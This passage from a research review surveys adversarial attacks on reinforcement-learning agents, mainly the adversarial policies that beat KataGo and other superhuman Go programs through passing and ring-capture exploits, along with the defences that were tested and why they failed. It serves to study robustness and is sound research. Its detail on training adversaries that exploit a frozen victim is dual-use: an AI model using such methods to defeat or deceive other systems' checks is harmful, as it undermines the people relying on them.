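Korkmaz also tested policies trained with the SA and RADIAL methods to resist attacks. At the settings in the table, most of these policies collapsed along with the ordinary ones, so the comparison can show little difference between them. The clearest exception was BankHeist under blur, where the SA policy lost 0.3% of its score and the ordinary policy lost 98%.

When the strength of each change was varied, the defended policies lost more performance than the ordinary ones over a wide range of strengths. At brightness settings from 3.1 to 20.0, the defended policies collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary policy was barely affected.

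Korkmaz explains this by the kind of detail each change affects. Optimised attacks mostly add fine texture, so training against them teaches a policy to ignore it. Changes in brightness and contrast affect broad areas of the picture, and the training may leave a policy more sensitive to such changes. This explanation fits the results of Ford and colleagues, who found that adversarial training helped classifiers with grainy noise but hurt them with fog and contrast. It would also explain why the SA policy resisted blur, although the RADIAL policy did not in BankHeist.

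Later work points to the same conclusion. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) calculated which changes to the image most disturb a policy's choice of action, then looked for patterns shared across many frames. Robustly trained policies were still sensitive to certain changes, but these differed from the changes that disturbed ordinary policies and varied much more over time.

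### Errors that ordinary inputs rarely reach

An alternative view is that attacks succeed by moving inputs away from the kind of data the network learned from. The inputs that occur in the world, often called the data manifold, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Training does little to constrain the network's outputs outside that part.

This is hard to test on photographs, because nobody can say exactly which altered photographs a camera could have taken. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) therefore generated images of curves and trained a network to decide whether each curve crosses itself. Because they drew every curve from a known formula, they could check whether the formula could still produce an altered image, and recalculate the right answer.

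After training on 66 million images, the network classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. An attack that changed the pixels too little to notice easily cut accuracy to 12.86%. When the attacker could change only the numbers the formula uses to draw the curve, so that the result was always a genuine curve, the most effective attack left accuracy at 94.8%. The remaining mistakes tended to be on hard cases, where a tiny change in the curve would change the right answer.

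Networks trained on one family of curves also scored at least 97.59% on a family drawn by a different formula. They therefore performed well on new images and under one change of conditions, even though almost every image had harmful inputs close to it.

This is consistent with Ford and colleagues' findings, because Gaussian noise also takes an image off the manifold. A network can therefore make errors on noisy images and on images close to clean ones while making few errors on the clean images. When Kindermans and Staats added noise to the training images, accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Noise training had helped much less with real photographs, and even for the curves it was less effective at higher resolution. Accuracy was 88.52% with four times as many pixels and an attack of the same strength per pixel.

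Some evidence suggests that attacked observations are unusual for policies too. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, measured the curvature of a policy's loss around Atari frames. The curvature differed enough between ordinary and attacked frames to detect attacks, including several designed to evade the detector. But unusual inputs may still be harmful, and they can occur without an attack, since a dirty lens or a failing sensor also produces inputs unlike the training data.

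### Tests on control tasks

The most direct test would be to measure how much performance each of many agents loses under attack and under natural changes, then check whether the two losses are correlated. Recent studies mostly compare training methods instead, which gives indirect evidence.

One method that Chen and colleagues tested, ATLA-SA-PPO, trains an agent against a learned attacker that alters its observations. It did best when observations changed, a category that includes sensor noise and bias as well as attacks. It also did best when the agent's actions were altered before reaching the motors, which its training had not included, so resistance to attack carried over to some extent. But when the physics changed or commands arrived late, the best method was DR-SAC, which trains without an attacker and varies properties such as gravity and motor strength by up to 10%.

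Even the carry-over isn't clearly due to training against the attacker. ATLA-SA-PPO also trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for ordinary PPO, and it could remember past observations.

The overall advantage of robust methods shrank as conditions got worse, from 10.3 points on a normalised scale under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe. When Chen and colleagues combined several kinds of change, ATLA-SA-PPO fell below half its normal score.

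Random noise can do harm without an attacker. Wibowo and colleagues report figures from *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark in which Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut a PPO agent's return on HalfCheetah from 5,751 to 901. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, an undefended PPO agent on the same task lost only about 12% of its return to random changes of up to 0.15. The two studies probably scaled the robot's readings differently. A claim that an agent is robust to random noise means little unless it gives the size of the noise relative to the signal.

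On a driving task, resistance to attack did not carry over well to random noise. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) exposed several attack-resistant policies to random noise of size 0.05. One, DARRL, sometimes changed its action by more than 0.2, while the paper's own method stayed within 0.15. This is fairly weak evidence because the test measured changes in steering and speed commands, not crashes.

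Wibowo and colleagues warn against generalising from one kind of change, partly because of results such as those for SVEA, a method for learning from images, in the driving simulator CARLA. SVEA's return was about 90 in training and 98 under mild changes in weather and lighting, but 3.3 on new road layouts. The type of change also determined which of two other methods, PIE-G and SGQN, did better on a task with a robotic hand. PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time under severe colour changes and SGQN 32%, but with a very different camera position PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%.

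The size of a change is also a poor predictor of its effect on performance. Chen and colleagues tested π₀.₅, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on fitting a battery into a computer mouse. They scored the model by how closely it followed a recorded demonstration. Strong blur altered the images by only 13% but cut the score to a third of normal. A brightness change about seven times as large barely lowered the score, although brightness changes had made the defended Atari policies fail.

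Searching for the worst case during training seems to help when the search covers what will later change. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) trained policies in simulations with varied physics, concentrating on the versions that the current policy handled worst. These policies coped better with unfamiliar physics than those from earlier robust methods. The adversary and the test both changed the physics, so the result is not evidence that resisting altered observations would have the same benefit.

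### Inferring behaviour off-distribution

How much a nearby failure reveals depends first on what will change. If the agent will face random noise in thousands of inputs, a nearby failure is a warning, and the distance formula gives a rough estimate of the error rate. But a tester who knows the noise level can add that noise and count the errors, which Ford and colleagues point out is far easier than finding the nearest error. Unlike an attack score, the error count doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. Andam and colleagues found that testers who try too few attackers overestimate robustness.

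For changes such as a new camera angle, the agent's training matters more. Korkmaz's Atari agents failed under both attacks and simple changes, probably because they had been trained on pictures with almost no variation. When an agent's training is that narrow, a successful attack is a reasonable hint that other changes will cause trouble. The same inference would have been wrong for the curve classifier, which was trained on 66 million varied examples.

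A failed attack is even weaker evidence about performance under noise or changed conditions. The digit classifier resisted small changes but did worse in noise, and the defended Atari policies did worse when the brightness changed. Withstanding attacks on its observations does not show that a policy will handle different lighting.

Some off-distribution failures occur even when the agent's observations are accurate. A robot on a slippery floor may read every joint angle correctly and still fall, and a Go program can misplay a position that almost never came up in training, even though its input shows the board exactly. The distance to the nearest harmful observation does not predict these failures.

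## How were superhuman Go programs beaten?

The attack that beat superhuman Go programs grew out of experiments on simulated humanoids, in which Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to defeat one particular victim. As in the learned observation attacks, the victim's policy stays fixed, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the opponent. The attacker has to see the victim's actions but doesn't need its weights.

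The victims had trained by self-play, in this case against earlier versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

### Winning by moving strangely

The adversaries never learned to play the games well. In a penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper stayed on the ground, like the defender that lay down and beat the runner. In sumo, a player who falls loses at once, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Kneeling adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games against two other sumo victims, less than ordinary opponents did.

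To find out why such behaviour works, Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of the victim's network, the outputs of its internal units. They fitted a statistical model to the activations during play against a normal opponent, then measured how probable the activations were against other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activations, but an opponent that moved at random produced activations that were only slightly more probable, and it won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the running game. So unusual activations can't be the whole explanation. Training the adversary must have picked out the few unusual positions that also make the victim fail.

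The adversaries were also less successful when they controlled less of what the victim observed. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the victim's observation in sumo between humanoids, but only 15 in sumo between four-legged "ants", where the adversary won far less often. This fits the pattern in image attacks, where attackers do better when they can change more inputs. But this compares only two kinds of body, and a four-legged body is presumably also harder to topple.

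These victims were not experts at anything, and a humanoid can fall over after a slightly wrong step. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked a much harder target in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They chose KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. A Go player chooses among separate moves, so it can't lose through a small error in physical movement.

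### Exploitability and circles of wins

Exploitability measures how much a perfectly chosen opponent can gain against an agent. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the agent π may play on either side, then

exploitability(π) = ½ [max over σ of u₁(σ, π) + max over σ of u₂(π, σ)].

Here σ is the opponent's policy, and u₁ and u₂ are the first and second players' average payoffs. An opponent that achieves the maximum is a best response. Perfect play has an exploitability of zero, because averaging over the two sides cancels any advantage the rules give to one of them.

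In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to always choose paper. Paper wins half the games, loses a quarter and ties the rest, so the player's exploitability is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, and one who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

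Researchers have calculated exploitability exactly for a form of poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, but Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. The practical alternative is to train an opponent and measure how well it does. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might exist. Timbers and colleagues tested how close the bound can come to the true value by using their method on players whose exploitability was known. Against a player who acts at random in two-player limit Texas hold'em, their trained opponent won about 90% of what was possible.

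A high win rate alone doesn't show that an adversary has found a specific weakness, since a much stronger player would also win nearly every time. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats an amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. Game theorists call this relationship non-transitive. It couldn't exist if skill at Go were a single scale on which the higher player wins. An adversary that loses to amateurs can't be beating KataGo through better play, so it must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

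Even weak human players could beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the strongest version by 36.5 points playing black and by 65.5 playing white. The researchers also let the public play the adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary was at some disadvantage in these games because its search predicted KataGo's moves rather than a human's. Wang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the adversary also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

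### How Go and KataGo work

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The winner is the player who controls more of the board, after White receives a few extra points for moving second.

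KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network takes the board and recent moves as input and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. People often call these the policy network and the value network, although they share most of their layers.

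Before each move, KataGo uses both outputs in a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. Each visit follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a new position, which the value network then assesses. At KataGo's turns, the search follows the move c with the highest

V(c) + α π(c) √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average assessment of the positions examined after c, and π(c) is the policy network's probability for c. N is the number of visits to the current position, n(c) is the number of those visits that went on to c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability but few visits. At the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view. KataGo generally plays the move with the most visits.

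A short search can overlook a good move that the policy network rates very low. After 50 visits, an untried move with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 0.5 × √49 × α = 3.5α. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.007α, so the search is unlikely to examine it.

The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player even with a single visit per move, when it just follows its policy network. They estimate that it is superhuman from about 128 visits per move. This estimate chains together ratings from matches between programs, so it assumes that skill is transitive, and the attack is a counterexample. But ELF OpenGo, one of the programs in the chain, had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and there is little reason to doubt that KataGo was superhuman in ordinary play.

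### Training an opponent for KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained a separate network, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. In this grey-box attack, the adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its outputs during both training and play, but could not read the weights.

The adversary's network started with random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, needing about a fiftieth of the computation to assess a position. It learned from games between the adversary and KataGo, using only the positions where it was the adversary's turn to move. If it had also learned from KataGo's moves, it would have started to imitate the player it was supposed to exploit.

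The most important change was to make the adversary's search draw KataGo's moves from KataGo's own policy network. The adversary's networks still guide its own moves. A program that trains by self-play can use its own policy network to predict its opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy of itself, but such a search would usually reject a trap that a competent opponent could escape. If KataGo tends to overlook a trap, the moves drawn from its network will tend not to escape it, so the adversary can plan to set that trap.

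This prediction is exact only when KataGo plays without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues mostly used the faster version, with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

The adversary first trained against a weak early version of KataGo, because a network with random weights would lose every game against KataGo at full strength and have little to learn from. KataGo's developers had published networks from its whole training history, so once the adversary won more than half its games, it could move on to a stronger one. In the longer of the two main training runs, it eventually reached the strongest network, whose search was then increased in stages, up to 131,072 visits per move. In those later stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving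 on.

Wang and colleagues also tracked how much computing they used, because anyone could in principle beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer, and the researchers did not want to count that as an attack.

### The passing exploit

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary claimed one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, which KataGo otherwise controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary also passed, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

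The result depends on the scoring rules. When humans finish a game, they agree on which stones could not avoid capture and remove them before scoring. The matches used a variant of the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which the computer generally scores the stones where they stand. The adversary's scattered stones therefore prevented KataGo from counting the surrounding area as its own, even though KataGo could have captured them by playing on.

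KataGo lost 247 games in a sample of 250, although its value network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move in every game. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

Critics objected that a human referee would have awarded these games to KataGo. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these scoring rules, received them as part of its input, and had its optional features for human-style play switched off. KataGo did fail at the task it was set, but the exploit is weak evidence about superhuman play because it depends on KataGo's decision about when to stop playing and nearly disappears once KataGo searches. At 16 visits per move, the adversary won only 8% of games, even when it used the more accurate version of its search.

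Wang and colleagues patched the weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass until its only legal moves were inside already secure territory. The first adversary then lost every game. The patch left KataGo about as strong as before, although it sometimes forced KataGo to move when passing would have been better.

### The cyclic exploit

Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it learned to exploit a different weakness. It captures a large group of KataGo's stones that form a closed loop. This attack does not depend on passing or on a dispute over scoring.

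In a sample game, the adversary, playing white, opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group that by normal standards could not survive. KataGo surrounded it with a ring of black stones. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded that ring. KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move at any time until move 189, when the adversary closed the last escape. An expert on the team judged that even someone who had played for a few months might have seen the danger.

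The table shows how often this adversary won, using 600 visits per move. "Patched" means that KataGo had the restriction on passing.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patched | 1 | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
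| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The results against the unpatched version rule out the patch itself as the cause. In terms of exploitability, if the adversary plays each colour equally often, a 97.3% win rate gives it an average payoff of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. This is close to the maximum of 1, even though no human could expect to beat the program in normal play.

The 72% win rate comes from 50 games, so it could easily be off by 10 percentage points or more. Still, the adversary, a beginner-level player, won most of its games against a program that needs over an hour per move on a fast home computer. More search lowered the adversary's win rate but was far from a practical defense.

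Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and much more computing than the attack on the humanoids. Most of it went to running KataGo's search in the later stages. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

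For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value network gives it more than a 99% chance of winning. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games it swings between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat before it settles. The adversary's estimate is less extreme and changes more gradually. An operator who relied on KataGo's confidence would therefore get no warning until the game was lost. Wu suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once and so greatly overestimates the ring's safety.

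The margins are usually very large, because the adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, includes eight games against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. The team's expert also studied ten games that the adversary lost to a weaker setting of KataGo. In all ten, the adversary had built a ring or come within one stone of building one. In four, it could have captured the ring but did not, partly because its search predicted that KataGo would keep overlooking the danger.

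### Other programs and a human attacker

To check whether the weakness was an accident of one network's training, Wang and colleagues tested the same adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000.

Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and a player of beginner strength should practically never do so. The adversary's search also still used KataGo's network to predict replies, even though it was playing other programs.

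Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, provided much stronger evidence that the programs share the weakness. He studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against the strongest bot available there, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play starts. A human professional given nine stones would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

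Pelrine followed the same plan as the adversary. He built a small group for the program to surround, surrounded the resulting ring, and made its capture certain before the program reacted. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

His wins show that the exploit is a general strategy that doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or an obscure pattern of stones. Other players have since used it against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. These results support a conclusion about a family of Go programs, but a fairly narrow one, since KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all combine a neural network with tree search in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi.

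An amateur can beat the adversary by playing ordinary Go, but in these tests it took an expert who had studied the adversary's games to beat KataGo with its strategy.

### The attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues had independently developed a very similar attack at DeepMind and used it on a private replica of AlphaZero. Their search also queries the victim's policy for the victim's moves. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move.

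Two teams succeeded against separately trained programs, which makes it less likely that KataGo was an isolated case. But it is unclear whether the AlphaZero victim was superhuman at 800 visits, because nobody had tested it against people or against KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared it with three other players of known strength and got three different estimates, ranging from roughly the world's top 300 to slightly better than the best human. KataGo is clearly superhuman at ten million visits. It is also public, so outsiders could check the result, and Wu and many others in the computer Go community confirmed it.

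### Adding meaningless stones

A different approach is to edit a position and see whether the program still finds a good move. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two meaningless stones to positions from recorded games. A stone counted as meaningless if playing it changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. A strong version of KataGo, with 800 visits per move, made these estimates. The attack succeeded if the victim chose a good move in the original position but, after the edit, chose one that cut its chance of winning by at least 50 points.

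Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself. When KataGo used no search, they found a successful attack in every game by adding two stones to the board. When it used 50 visits per move, they found one in 68% of games. In one example, KataGo could have captured a large group but saved four of its own stones instead.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the edited positions and quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of cases. They could also see that the victim's new move was wrong in every case where it had played without search, but in only 70% of cases where it had used search, as those errors tended to be subtler. Across four programs, the stronger ones chose moves more robustly, but their value estimates were not consistently more robust.

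Wang and colleagues criticise this attack as unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and the edited history implies that KataGo has just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a chosen move could win more easily by making it resign.

Experiments by Lan and colleagues partly support this. They found that the attack often works because the network relies too heavily on the last move. When they averaged the network's output over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of two-stone attacks on the network without search fell from 100% to 89%, and that of one-stone attacks fell from 84% to 58%. So the unusual history explains some of the failures but leaves a large share unexplained.

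Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found. They also criticise the passing exploit because KataGo would have won under normal human scoring. That criticism does not apply to the cyclic exploit, which ends with KataGo's stones captured on the board.

### Legal moves and accurate inputs

In the cyclic exploit, KataGo receives the actual board at every turn, whereas an observation attack gives the agent false inputs. The adversary can influence only which legal positions arise. Because it doesn't alter the input, no perturbation bound applies, and the ring of stones does not have to resemble any position that KataGo would normally reach.

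Defences that clean up altered inputs therefore don't help here, and neither do certificates that cover only small changes to the observation. An attacker also doesn't need access to KataGo's inputs during a game. Training the adversary required querying a copy of the network, but Pelrine needed only records of the adversary's games.

The cyclic exploit is also clearer evidence of a fault in the agent than an attack like SHIFT, which can remove information the agent needs. In the sample game, KataGo had all the information it needed to save the ring, and a human beginner might have found the saving move.

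## Why did the weakness survive self-play, search and retraining?

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and vulnerable rings of stones almost never came up in those games. The network therefore had little chance to learn how to judge them, although self-play should in theory lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. David Wu, KataGo's developer, later added positions with such rings to its training, which stopped the original attacker but not new ones trained against the updated networks.

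### What self-play does under ideal conditions

Suppose a program learning Go through self-play could visit every position many times and store a separate value for each. It would first learn the right values for positions one move from the end, where the result follows immediately. It would use those values to correct its estimates for positions two moves from the end, and so on back to the empty board. The program would then play perfectly, with an exploitability of zero. No trap could survive, because a copy that found one would win, and the stored values would come to reflect the losing copy's mistake.

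Self-play also automatically gives a learner the gradually harder challenges it needs, because its opponent is equally strong, according to CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, a post by the researchers who attacked KataGo.

The choice of training opponent matters even in simple games. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and every version loses to the next. If each new version instead trains to beat the average of all earlier ones, that average converges on playing each move a third of the time, which nobody can exploit. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this procedure, called fictitious play, works for every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

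KataGo's training falls well short of these ideals. Go has far too many positions to visit, so the network has to estimate most values from the positions it was trained on, which come mainly from its own play. Both sides use the same network. If it overrates the safety of a ring, the side that owns the ring has no reason to protect it, and the other side has no reason to attack it. The ring then usually survives, which seems to confirm the mistaken estimate.

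In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) suspect self-play for a similar reason. They argue that playing an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. They did not test this by training a program another way.

### Why rings are hard to learn

Wu gave a more specific explanation in 2023, in the online discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional at the time, so each layer mostly passed information between neighbouring points on the board. Such a network can count the liberties of a long group by passing partial counts from stone to stone over dozens of layers. For example, if a stone receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty to the north, it passes a count of four to the west.

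This method of counting liberties works on a group that branches without closing on itself. On a ring, the count can go round and add the same liberties again, so the network might count ten liberties on a ring that has five. A correct method would have to track which points it had already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn.

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the error consistently disappeared. He also tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which are independent copies of AlphaZero's design, and all three badly misjudged the rings. These tests show that the ring causes the error, but they don't show what calculation the network performs. Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data were the main reasons, and less sure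 of the details.

He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. If self-play matched that rate, at most about 57,000 of KataGo's 57 million training games would have contained one. A flawed counting method would still have worked in more than 99.9% of games, so training would have done little to correct it.

In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gave a second example of a rule that fails on rings. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group's stones, and a group with two real eyes is safe from capture. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is normally false. But a group that forms a loop can have two eyes that look false by this rule and still be safe. People also find this confusing at first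 but usually understand it after a few examples.

Adding examples helps the network less because fights involving rings vary so much. Wu says they differ in how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share them, how big any eyes are, and whether three or four groups are fighting at once. Ten features with two settings each would give 1,024 kinds of fight. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces huge numbers of them, and what the network learns from those doesn't carry over well enough to rings.

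Search should make up for some of these errors, but the same network guides it. The network still evaluates a line as a win if it stops before the capture. If the capture is 20 moves away and each step offers three plausible moves, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. The search examines only a tiny fraction of them, and a network that misjudges the ring may direct it away from the important ones. This would explain why more search lowered the original attacker's win rate without bringing it close to zero.

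### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested training from positions that contain rings, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network architecture as defences. They regard Go as a favourable place to seek robustness because the programs play far better than people on average, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a program can in principle become harder to exploit without playing worse. The ring attack is also simple enough to explain to a novice.

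The researchers wanted a program that would not make game-losing blunders a human would avoid, and that an attacker would need a lot of computing power to learn to beat. More speculatively, they wanted extra search to overcome the program's weaknesses efficiently.

The table shows how often attackers beat each network after training against it. The first row gives the original attack for comparison.

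| Network | Attack | Network's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Fine-tuned ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
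| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In December 2022, KataGo's main training run began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. As Go players found more kinds of ring, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Two months after the run reached that level, Wu reported that the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving.

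The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further against a network from May 2023, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. By December 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much of the seeded training, yet Tseng and colleagues produced an attacker that won 65% of games at the same number of visits.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from that attack and from the separate gift attack to the training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which beat the May 2024 network by using a larger, oblong ring. A human expert could also carry out attacks on the networks trained with such positions.

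Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence, starting with the undefended network and the original attacker. In each round, they trained the defender until its win rate stopped rising, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker until it won most of its games or used up its computing budget. This gave the defender far more practice against attacks than KataGo's main run did, and nobody had to write positions by hand.

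The final defender lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. To test it against a new attacker, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of the original attacker, which had not yet learned to build rings, and trained it against the final defender without access to the defenders from earlier rounds. The new attacker still learned a ring attack, and won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits per move. With eight times as much search, the defender almost always won.

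The defender was less safe than that 4% suggests. The ninth-round attacker, which had trained through all the earlier rounds and then against the final defender, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. It favoured a small group inside the ring. People find the different versions of the attack about equally easy to handle, but the network evidently did not generalise from one version to another.

Later defenders still beat the earlier attackers, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to training data that included games from all the previous rounds. This result doesn't fit well with a contributor's suggestion in the 2023 discussion that a network trained repeatedly might forget how to avoid rings in one corner while learning to avoid them in another. The defenders remembered the old attacks but didn't learn enough from them to handle new ones.

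The other defence used a vision transformer to test whether convolution caused the weakness. In a transformer, every point on the board can use information from every other point within a single layer, so the network does not have to pass a count from stone to stone. Wu had said in 2023 that he did not know whether this would help.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer through self-play, using 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it matches top human players at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games against the original attacker, which had never trained against it and loses to amateurs. An attacker fine-tuned against the transformer won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, and a human expert could repeat the attack.

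The transformer has the same weakness, so convolution isn't a necessary cause, and Wu's account of liberties counted from neighbour to neighbour can't be the full explanation. Scarce data is still a plausible cause, because the transformer also learned from ordinary self-play. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper transformer, or another architecture, might solve the problem.

Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got better results in 2025 by combining convolutional and transformer layers. They trained a ten-block convolutional network and a ten-block hybrid on a million games between strong human players. Both then played 720 games against the original attacker, starting from positions in which a ring had already formed. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the hybrid.

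The architecture therefore affects how well a network judges rings, even if it doesn't remove the weakness. The 70% result also suggests that the weakness can arise without self-play, since this network learned from human games, where such rings are also rare. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the hybrid, and seeded training had also looked successful against the original attacker.

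### The gift attack

In one attack on the December 2023 network, the attacker learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no good reason, a tactic unrelated to rings. To encourage the attacker to explore, Tseng and colleagues had started from the same kind of early version that they later used against the nine-round defender.

After the attacker captures the two stones, KataGo needs to capture one stone in return. The attacker arranges the stones so that this move would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. Because KataGo can't recapture, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

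KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its input marks the moves they forbid. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. The choice of rule almost never affects the right move. Similar shapes also occur fairly often in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the exchange is harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as safe and ignore the rule.

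This explains why KataGo overlooks the danger, but not why it offers the stones. Tseng and colleagues point out that the exchange would not help KataGo even without the superko rule.

A perfect defence against ring attacks would not have stopped the gift attack, which won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman. Training the attacker took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo. However, the gift attack becomes less effective than the ring attacks as KataGo searches more. Wu attributes this to the mistake being only two or three moves deep, which makes it easier for search to find than a capture many moves away.

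### What the defences achieved

The defences helped, even though attacks still succeeded against them. A defender needs little computing to learn to resist any one attack that stays fixed. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

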